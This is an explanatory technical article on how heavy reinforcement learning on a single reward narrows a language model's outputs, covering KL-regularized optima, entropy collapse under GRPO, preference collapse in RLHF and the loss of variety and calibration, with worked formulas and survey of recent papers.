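# Does heavy optimization on one reward make a language model less responsive to other objectives?

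## What does it mean for a model to stop responding to other objectives?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. Developers often use reinforcement learning (RL) in the later stages of training. The model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. The *policy* is researchers' term for the model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

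A reward usually measures one thing, such as whether a maths answer is correct. People may also want the model to follow formatting requests, write readably, or say so when a problem has no solution. Anything they want that the training reward does not measure is a *secondary objective*. Long training on a single reward may make a model less *responsive*, meaning that its behaviour changes less when it is given an instruction or a new reward aimed at something else. "Less responsive" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

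### How developers train a language model

In pre-training, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a *base model*, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models respond to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with John McCain, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

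Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but changes the data to example conversations, so the model learns to imitate good responses. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps: people judge samples of the model's output, a *reward model* learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well on the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model.

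Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model used in RLHF with a program. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The program extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match. For code, the program runs tests.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model that made RLVR popular, describes an example of heavy optimization. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the models in the paper, went straight from pre-training to RL, with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between set tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million scored answers. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

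### One step of reinforcement learning

Take a model that a developer trains only on whether its maths answers are correct. In each step the current policy writes several responses to the same question, called *rollouts*, and a checker scores them. The training algorithm then has to work out how good each score is for that particular question, since a correct answer to an easy question carries little information. This relative score is the *advantage*. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used, computes it by comparing the rollouts with each other:

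A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token gets the advantage of its rollout, and the algorithm raises the probability of tokens in correct rollouts and lowers the probability of tokens in wrong ones in proportion to that advantage. A clipping rule stops the update for a token once its probability has moved too far from its value when the rollouts were generated.

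If all 16 rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question teaches nothing. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so the version in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which covers right-or-wrong rewards, includes a tiny constant that stabilizes the standard deviation.)

Nothing else about the response affects the calculation. A tidy correct solution and a correct one that switches between English and Chinese both get +1.73. A habit that the checker doesn't measure can still become more or less common if it appears at different rates in correct and wrong rollouts.

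### Distance from the start, and spread

Developers often charge the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model from which RL starts. The charge is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the training objective with the penalty included is:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π

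In these formulas, x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π_ref the reference model, and E an average. The coefficient β scales the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a quadratic equation by factoring half the time and by the quadratic formula the other half, and the trained policy factors 90% of the time. Counting only the choice of method, the divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so the penalty for this shift would be about 0.0004, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty never measured the full distance from the original model. According to Lambert, many later reasoning projects dropped the penalty.

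*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. At a single position it is

H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v)

summed over all possible tokens v. A 50/50 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, a 90/10 choice 0.33 and a 99/1 choice 0.06; at zero the policy always writes the same thing. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, average this quantity over all tokens in the model's responses to training prompts. That is a convenient number to track, but it has two limits. It describes the policy on the training prompts, so low entropy on maths questions tells us little about poems. It also counts a choice between "so" and "therefore" just as it counts a choice between two methods of proof.

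### Four ways to be less responsive

Suppose the maths training is over, and people now also want the model to give a second method for solving a problem, answer in lower case, and admit when a problem cannot be solved. Later they decide to train it to be brief.

The second method measures *variety*. Researchers can sample a hundred answers to the same quadratic equation and count how many use factoring, the quadratic formula or something else. If the split was 50/45/5 before training and is 99/1/0 afterwards, the samples have become less varied. For problems with a checkable answer, variety can be measured indirectly with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A policy that solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If training pushes some problems from 10% to 0%, pass@10 on those problems falls to 0%, even if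 average accuracy over all problems rises.

Casper and colleagues use *mode collapse* for the loss of diversity that RL causes, and they point out that it can help or harm. Their example of the benefit is an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". It does better to say "probably" every time than to say "yes" in nine conversations and "no" in the tenth.

A request to write in lower case tests *instruction following*, and it is relatively easy to measure because a program can check the result. The useful measure is how much more often the model writes in lower case with the instruction than without it, because a model that always writes in lower case passes every test of the instruction without responding to it.

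Admitting that a problem cannot be solved is a *quality outside the reward*, but the reward is not neutral toward it. If every problem in the training set has an answer, "this has no solution" always scores 0. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts fail on a hard problem and one succeeds with a lucky guess. The guess gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26, including any that honestly gave up. Training therefore makes such admissions less likely, whereas the same reward does not directly score the use of lower case. To measure this effect, researchers can test the model on a mix of impossible and solvable problems and record how often it says "no solution" to each kind. They need both kinds because a model that says it to every problem isn't distinguishing between them.

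DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows the same kind of loss in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's output was hard to read, that it mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, and that its performance on writing and open-domain questions was limited. DeepSeek attributes these problems to training that focused narrowly on reasoning.

Training a model for brevity tests how well it learns from a new reward. The natural experiment takes two copies of the model, one from before the maths training and one from after, and trains both with the same brevity reward and settings. It measures how many steps each copy needs to reach a given length and how much accuracy it loses on the way. The heavily trained copy might be slower for two reasons. First, short answers may have become rare. If the reward is 1 for any answer under 200 words, and 5% of the model's answers are that short, 56%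 of groups of 16 rollouts will contain at least one for the algorithm to reinforce. If only 0.1% are that short, the figure is 1.6%, and the model learns nothing from nearly all groups. Second, the network may have lost *plasticity*, the ability to learn something new efficiently, so that it gains less from each example even when there are enough examples. A graded reward, which increases slightly for every word saved, would mostly remove the first problem but not the second.

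Lambert writes that models with a lot of post-training (the stages after pre-training) can be "much harder to change", and advises developers to start from a base model if they want to steer behaviour such as excessive refusal. This is practical advice given without an experiment, and it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### A changed default or a lost ability

A model can stop giving a second method in two ways that are easy to confuse. It may no longer offer one unprompted but still produce one when asked, or it may be unable to produce one even on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) measures the two separately for viewpoints in a controlled study. It distinguishes *default collapse*, where a single viewpoint dominates when the prompt specifies none, from a loss of *steerability*, the ability to adopt a viewpoint on request, and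 neither implies the other.

Some invented figures show why the distinction matters. They give the share of answers that contain a valid second method:

| Model | Prompt does not mention it | Prompt asks for a second method |
|---|---|---|
| Before the maths training | 30% | 95% |
| After, with a changed default | 0% | 95% |
| After, with a lost ability | 0% | 20% |

When the prompt doesn't ask for the second method, both trained models use it 0% of the time. The first model needs only an extra sentence in the prompt to use it. The second has a real problem, since it reaches only 20% when asked, though a better prompt or a few worked examples might raise that. A model can lose a behavior partially, and failure with one prompt wording is weak evidence that the behavior is lost.

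### Why a lower score is not enough

The same reasoning applies to most secondary objectives. A drop in the score shows that the model's behaviour has changed, but finding out whether the model still responds to the objective requires trying to reverse that change.

Take length. Before training, the model writes 300 words, or 150 if the prompt says "be brief". After training it writes 2,000 words, or 1,000 with the same instruction. On a test that demands fewer than 200 words, the score falls from full marks to zero. Yet the instruction still halves the length, exactly as it did before. Someone who needs short answers has lost something real, but to say that the model has stopped listening to the instruction would be wrong. (In absolute terms the instruction now removes 1,000 words where it used to remove 150, so even the choice between ratios and differences can change the verdict.)

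Scores also fall because of how the test is run. Lambert notes that some changes to prompt formatting can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly 0. A model that now writes long reasoning before every answer may hit a length limit, or put its answer somewhere the grading program doesn't check.

A lower score on another objective may also be a tradeoff for a higher reward. If the reward does not penalize mixing languages, training does not discourage it. When DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. The reasoning became more readable, with a slight loss in performance. DeepSeek trained R1 from the base model rather than from the finished R1-Zero, fine-tuning it on several thousand readable examples and then running RL with the language reward in place from the start. The result therefore shows that RL can produce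 readable reasoning when the reward includes it, but not how easily R1-Zero, already heavily trained, would have learned the same thing.

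## What kind of policy does a single reward ask for?

One way to study a training objective is to ask what policy it would produce if training worked perfectly. Real runs fall short of that, but if the best possible policy gives the same answer every time, better training only brings the model closer to doing so. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that many common settings have this kind of optimum.

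### Without a penalty

For a single prompt with no KL penalty, the objective is the average reward, and a policy maximizes it by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. If one response scores even slightly higher than all the others, the best policy always produces that response.

With a right-or-wrong reward, several policies usually tie for the highest average reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that the objective is flat across all policies that are always correct. For example, a model that always solves an equation by factoring and one that sometimes uses the quadratic formula instead both have an average reward of 1. In this case, the reward neither favours low variety nor prevents it.

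### The optimum with a KL penalty

The penalty breaks the tie. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the sums run over all responses y, and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximizing something under a constraint. Add the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), differentiate with respect to the probability of one response, and set the result to zero:

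r(y) − β · (ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives the best policy, π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the same for all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal probability of each response is its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β), divided by Z. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from π to π*, so π* is the target of training.

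Nobody can compute Z for a language model, since that would mean summing over every possible text. It cancels, however, when we compare two responses a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Most of the results below come from this ratio.

### Small differences in reward

Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely and one of them scores 0.1 higher. The first factor is 1, and β decides the rest:

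| β | How many times likelier the better response is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10^43 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value for β, and DeepSeek used it. DeepSeek also regularly replaced the reference model, which weakened the penalty further, because each new reference already contained the effect of the previous stage and the exponents add up. If each of R1-Zero's 26 stages had reached its optimum, the result would match a single run with β at about 0.00004.

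When the reference model favours the lower-scoring answer, the two factors pull in opposite directions and β decides which answer wins. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' toy examples, the first answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%. The second has a reward of 1.0 but a reference probability of only 0.26%. They are equally likely at the optimum when

β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (ln 0.017 − ln 0.0026) ≈ 0.132

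With the unrounded probabilities, the first answer is still 1.3 times as likely as the second at β = 0.15. At β = 0.10 the second is 1.8 times as likely as the first, and at β = 0.01 it is about 10 billion times as likely. So a policy can use both answers, but the developer has to choose β to suit the rewards and probabilities of those answers. A value that balances one pair can make a policy almost never give one of the answers in another pair.

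### Equal rewards

If both responses are correct and get the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and β drops out. A 15-to-1 ratio in the reference model is still 15 to 1 at the optimum, whether the penalty is strong or weak. Suppose a reference model answers a question correctly by factoring 30% of the time and correctly by the quadratic formula 2% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, the optimum is:

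| | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by factoring | 30% | 52.6% | 93.7% |
| Correct, by the formula | 2% | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| Wrong | 68% | 43.9% | 0.01% |

Lowering β further changes almost nothing. The policy approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. In this example, the quadratic formula has become three times as common. GX-Chen and colleagues stress a drawback of the same result, that a correct answer the reference model rarely gives stays rare relative to other correct answers at any β. With right-or-wrong rewards, then, the ideal policy's variety comes from the reference model.

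But the filtered model scores only slightly higher than a policy that always factors. Both are always right. The filtered model's divergence from the reference model is −ln 0.32, or 1.14, and the always-factoring policy's is −ln 0.30, or 1.20 (counting each method as one response). At β = 0.001, their scores differ by about 0.00006, which is less than a policy would gain by getting one more answer in 15,000 right.

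Experiments suggest that training often misses this target. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both numbers equally. They ran ordinary KL-regularized training with several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which was more likely at the start. When two answers have equal reward, the one that starts out less likely is still less likely at the optimum, so the runs that settled on 2 cannot have reached it.

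### Choosing a method without controlling its success

The derivation assumes that training can set the probability of every response separately. Real training has less control, because it can get a model to try factoring an equation but can't simply eliminate the model's mistakes.

Suppose factoring succeeds 95% of the time and the quadratic formula 90%, the reference model uses each equally often, and training can change only the choice of method. Each method then behaves like a single response whose reward is its success rate. The success rates differ by 0.05, so at β = 0.001 the optimal policy is e^50 (about 5 × 10^21) times as likely to use factoring as the quadratic formula, even though a correct answer earns the same reward by either method. A difference of only half a percentage point would give the better method 99% of the probability.

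Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a general version of this result in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They define a strategy as a group of responses whose probabilities training tends to raise or lower together. Once the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on the best one. Their theorem also covers a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. The theorem treats each strategy's reward as fixed, but in a real run the model may also get better at the weaker strategy, which would narrow the gap.

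Dymetman gives an example small enough to compute exactly. A response is three tokens long, each token is 0, 1 or 2, and the response is correct if the first and last tokens match. The policy picks each token based only on the previous one, so it picks the third without access to the first. It can reliably be correct by repeating one token. At β = 0.2, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the other six correct sequences. Other policies with the same short memory come much closer to the filtered model, but they are correct less often, and at low β accuracy outweighs everything else. A language model has far more memory than this, so the example shows the mechanism but not how strong it is in practice.

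### Why the leading answer pulls ahead

Dymetman also tried a policy with full memory, which could represent the filtered model exactly. Training it at low β still ended near a single answer, so limited control can't be the whole explanation. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the average reward itself, which RL researchers call the *expected return*.

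In the average, each answer's reward counts in proportion to how often the policy gives that answer. Their analysis uses a simple policy with one adjustable score per answer, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. Under gradient ascent, the score of answer i rises at the rate p_i · a_i, where p_i is its current probability and a_i is its advantage, here simply its reward minus the current average. The ratio of two answers therefore changes as follows:

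d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

The earlier model is right by factoring 30% of the time and by the formula 2% of the time. Its average reward is 0.32, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.68. Factoring gets a push of 0.30 × 0.68 = 0.204, and the formula gets 0.02 × 0.68 = 0.014, so the gap widens even though the rewards are equal. If we follow the equation forward, the ratio grows from 15 to 1 to about 90 to 1 by the time accuracy reaches 95%. After that it grows more slowly, because the advantages shrink as the wrong answers disappear.

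A small experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows the same pattern. An agent moved through a grid with two goals of equal reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The agent, trained with GRPO, found both goals early in training, so exploration had not failed. But it ended up going to the goal with 35 paths almost every time, even with a bonus for high entropy.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under expected return, but that conclusion applies to training without a KL penalty. They accept that a carefully tuned penalty pushes back. At the penalized optimum, the pressure toward collapse and the penalty balance at the reference ratio. Their equation also depends on how they model learning. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models GRPO without their extra factor p_i and finds that the ratio between correct answers stays constant apart from random drift. In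 the toy GRPO runs in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), however, the ratios grew steadily, which supports Sinha and colleagues. They and GX-Chen and colleagues both propose changing the reward so that the target distribution itself is varied.

### From a small majority to near-certainty

In RLHF, exact ties between rewards are rare. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring a to b is

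P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The reward gap is then the logarithm of the odds among raters. A 51–49 split gives a gap of 0.04, and a 70–30 split gives 0.85.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, begin with the 51–49 case. Without a penalty, a policy trained on a perfectly accurate reward model gives the majority's answer every time. With a penalty, and two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, the odds at the optimum are the odds among raters raised to the power 1/β:

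| Raters who prefer answer a | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the division of opinion. Sharpening the majority view is useful if the question has a correct answer and most raters know it. But Xiao and colleagues consider cases such as a restaurant chain asking whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish, where the decision depends on how many customers want each.

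Xiao and colleagues call the near-disappearance of minority preferences *preference collapse*, and mainly argue that a lopsided reference model can cause it. Suppose β = 1 and raters prefer answer b to answer a by 70 to 30, but the reference model produces a 99 times as often as b. The optimal policy still produces a about 98% of the time. In pairs of responses sampled for two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's preference for one response over the other was usually close to 0 or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the longer of two responses tends to be far less likely.

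This measurement compares exact texts, so it is weaker evidence about opinions. A model can word the same opinion in a huge number of ways, so it may express that opinion often even if each wording is rare. Real reward models misjudge how strong preferences are, and β can partly correct the scale of the reward. In that case, Xiao and colleagues expect β's distorting effect to be fairly minor.

### Does the penalty keep every answer possible?

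With a KL penalty, the optimal policy π* gives nonzero probability to every response that the reference model does, because the exponential is never zero.

How much this helps depends on the size of the probability. In the example with equal rewards, the quadratic formula keeps about 6% of the probability, so 64% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain it. If an answer scores 0.1 less than an equally likely rival, only about 0.07% of groups would contain it at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, a computer sampling a billion responses per second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have produced it.

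In theory, even that loss is reversible. If the trained policy becomes the new reference model, β stays at 0.001, and a new reward scores the lost answer 0.2 above its rival, then the lost answer is 10^43 times likelier than its rival at the new optimum. In practice, the training algorithm would never sample the lost answer, so it could not reinforce it. An answer this unlikely is therefore of little use for later training unless a different prompt makes it common again.

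### Prompts that state another aim

The theory is least informative about prompts, because the derivation solves for each one separately, even for prompts as similar as "Solve this equation" and "Solve this equation with the quadratic formula". Suppose the reference model uses the formula in 95% of its correct answers to the second prompt. If the reward checks only correctness, that share is still 95% at the optimum for any β. Training to the optimum would therefore make the model more accurate without weakening the effect of the instruction.

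A reward that scores one answer higher regardless of the request would have the opposite effect. If the reference model gives the requested answer 99 times the probability of the other answer, but the other answer scores 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes the other answer about 10^41 times as likely as the requested one. The effect of heavy optimization therefore depends largely on whether the reward takes the instruction into account.

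Both calculations assume that the second prompt is in the training set. If it isn't, the objective doesn't depend on what the model does there, so any behaviour on that prompt is compatible with the optimum. But real networks use the same weights for every prompt, so training on one changes the answers to others. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that extreme confidence on a training prompt must extend to nearby prompts, because the network's scores vary continuously with its input. The argument does not establish how far the effect extends, or whether a prompt with an added instruction counts as nearby.

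## Why does entropy fall so fast during training?

The formula for the ideal policy describes where training would end, but not how fast it gets there. In practice, most of the policy's randomness disappears early in training. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and code problems. They rewarded correct answers and used no KL penalty. Over 2,400 gradient steps, policy entropy dropped sharply and then declined slowly toward zero. On average, 73% of the entropy drop and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 steps, and more than 90% of each came by step 800.

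Researchers call this *entropy collapse*. It leaves RL with few alternatives to reinforce.

### A formula linking entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that one simple equation fitted all their runs:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on test problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. The term exp(H) is roughly the number of tokens the policy is choosing between, so it is 2 for a 50/50 choice and 1 when there is no choice. With invented values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, accuracy is 31% at an entropy of 0.5, 47% at 0.1, and 50% at zero. Accuracy can't rise above that last figure, b − a, so a run that has reached an entropy of 0.1 can gain only three more percentage points.

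The equation also predicted later training results. When Cui and colleagues fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the predictions for the next 200 steps were typically off by 0.9 percentage points on maths and 1.2 on code. Switching between three RL algorithms did not change the constants. They concluded that RL trades entropy for reward at a rate set by the model and the data.

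The close fit between accuracy and entropy is weak evidence that gains in accuracy require a loss of entropy, because both change quickly and then level off. Cui and colleagues also warn that the relationship may not be universal, since other groups saw different patterns with other models or data.

### What one update does to entropy

At each position, the network gives every possible token k a score z_k, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

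p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Differentiating the entropy at that position, H, with respect to one logit gives

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k · (ln p_k + H)

A small increase in a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above exp(−H) and raises entropy if it is below. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy H is 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) and the threshold is 0.45, so only the first token is above it.

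| Change | New probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Raise the likeliest token's logit by 1 | 0.86, 0.09, 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Raise the rarest token's logit by 1 | 0.60, 0.17, 0.23 | 0.95 |

A training step changes all the logits at once. For small changes Δz_k, the effects add up:

ΔH ≈ −Σ p_k · (ln p_k + H) · Δz_k

The average of ln p_k under the policy is −H, so the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability is from the average. That makes the whole sum a covariance:

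ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz)

Entropy falls when an update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. Cui and colleagues adapted this result from a derivation by Jiacai Liu.

The reward affects entropy through Δz. Under the plain policy gradient with learning rate η, each logit changes by η · p_k · A_k, where A_k is the token's advantage. Suppose the most likely of the three tokens leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and each of the other two does 40% of the time. The average success rate is 54%, so the advantages (before GRPO's scaling) are +0.06, −0.14 and −0.14, and one step lowers entropy by about 0.020η. If instead the least likely token has the 60% success rate and the other two have 40%, one step raises entropy by only about 0.006η.

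Whether RL reduces entropy depends on whether the policy's likely choices are also its better ones. They usually are when pre-training has already made the model fairly good at the task. Consistent with this, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was higher on easy problems, where the model's confidence was more reliable, than on hard ones.

### Why the decreases win

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, separated the effects of reward and punishment. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems, starting from an entropy of 0.37. Entropy fell to 0.018 in ordinary training and to 0.015 when they used only tokens with zero or positive advantages. It rose to 0.88 when they used only tokens with zero or negative advantages. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled tokens,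 which are mostly ones that were already likely, so entropy falls. A negative advantage shifts probability from those tokens to the alternatives.

Training on a response tends to lower entropy when its advantage is positive and raise it when its advantage is negative. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this without the earlier derivation's unrealistic assumption that training can set each logit separately. GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, but the two effects did not cancel in the paper's experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base. Throughout training, the model gave its correct responses higher probabilities than its wrong ones, and updates to more probable responses change entropy more, so entropy fell overall.

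Training settings affect how fast entropy falls. In their ordinary run, Jin and colleagues made four updates with each batch of rollouts. When they made only one update per batch, entropy ended at 0.118. When they also limited training to 616 similar problems, it ended at 0.024.

The clipping rule also contributes, because it usually stops the algorithm from raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20%. A token at 1% therefore stops at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. As a result, the rule mainly holds back rare tokens in correct answers, whose growth would raise entropy. When the upper limit was raised to 28%, the run ended at an entropy of 0.54. Removing both the upper and lower limits gave only 0.067, probably because the probabilities of rare tokens in wrong answers could then fall freely as well.

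### How well the covariance predicts real updates

In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues plotted the covariance next to the fall in entropy at each step. Both started large and shrank, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. But two curves that start high and decline will look alike even if they don't move together from one step to the next. Jin and colleagues measured the step-by-step correlation between the two quantities in five training setups and found that it was generally small. They suspect the optimizer is the reason, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, whereas developers normally use AdamW, which rescales the update to each weight based on its past gradients.

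Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, tested the covariance on individual tokens. On three models, its correlation with the measured change in entropy never exceeded 0.05. They attribute this to the way Cui and colleagues calculated it, comparing each token's log-probability with an average over the whole batch. The derivative compares it with the entropy at the token's own position, which can reverse the sign of the predicted change. That entropy sets a threshold, and raising the probability of a token below the threshold increases entropy, while raising that of a token above it decreases entropy. Suppose a token has a probability of 40%. If the only other possible token has 60%, the threshold is 51%, so raising the first token's probability increases entropy. If there are four other tokens with 15% each, the threshold is 22%, so raising it decreases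 entropy.

A formula that uses the entropy at each position did much better, with correlations of about 0.4. Hao and colleagues then divided tokens into four groups, by whether the token was likely or unlikely and whether the answer was correct or wrong. In one group at a time, they doubled or removed the updates for 10% of the tokens. All four interventions raised entropy, as the theory predicted. The basic mechanism therefore looks sound, although even the better formula leaves much of the change at individual tokens unexplained.

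### Accuracy gains without the fall in entropy

The claim that accuracy has to be traded for entropy fares worse. In one run, Jin and colleagues added a bonus for entropy and adjusted it whenever entropy drifted from its starting value. With fixed a and b, Cui and colleagues' equation would predict almost no improvement. Accuracy rose just as much as in the ordinary run. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks, with 64 answers per problem:

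| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Entropy | Accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| Only zero or positive advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Entropy held near its starting value | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
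| Only zero or negative advantages | 0.88 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The runs with the lowest and highest entropy differ by a factor of about 60 in entropy and by 0.4 points in accuracy.

This doesn't refute Cui and colleagues, who limited their equation to training without entropy control. They broke the pattern themselves with Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, two methods that restrain the tokens with the highest covariance. Accuracy improved while entropy stayed far above its usual level, and they found no relationship between accuracy and the entropy level they set. So the ceiling applies to training without entropy control, not to the model itself.

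The correlation between entropy and accuracy also has no consistent sign. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on maths, Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.89 on a coding benchmark and +0.63 on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation on IF-Eval was −0.83.

Work from 2026 supports a weaker version of the law. *PAEC* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with three methods for controlling entropy. Entropy dropped quickly at the start under all four, and the curves separated only later. In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026), one model started RL on geometry problems with higher entropy than two others, and its entropy stayed higher throughout the recorded training. All three finished with a pass@16 between 72.4% and 73.5%. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) still lists how much entropy drives the gains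 from RL as an open question.

The best evidence that low entropy does some harm comes from long runs. Between 100,000 and 400,000 training samples, Li and colleagues' ordinary GRPO run improved from 75.2% to only 76.6% on MATH-500, a maths benchmark. With Entrocraft, their method for steering entropy, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 79.9%. The best schedule let entropy fall gradually, while training with a fixed entropy target of 0.5 became unstable after about 200,000 samples. Very high entropy also does harm, since a policy that writes too randomly produces few correct answers to learn from.

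Training is also likely to plateau near zero entropy because tokens that are already probable get only small updates. When the policy samples a token with probability p, the update to its logit is proportional to (1 − p) times the advantage. That product is half the advantage when p is 50% and one hundredth of it when p is 99%. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites the more general result that policy entropy limits the size of the gradient. Near-zero entropy is therefore a reasonable warning that a run is about to stall, but developers can get the accuracy without losing all of the entropy.

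### More confident, including when wrong

The fall in entropy also affects how well a model's confidence predicts whether its answers are right. A model is *well calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Jin and colleagues used a simpler test, comparing the average log-probability per token in correct and wrong responses. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B clearly gave correct responses higher probabilities. After GRPO, both kinds had become more probable but the gap between them had narrowed, so the model's confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right.

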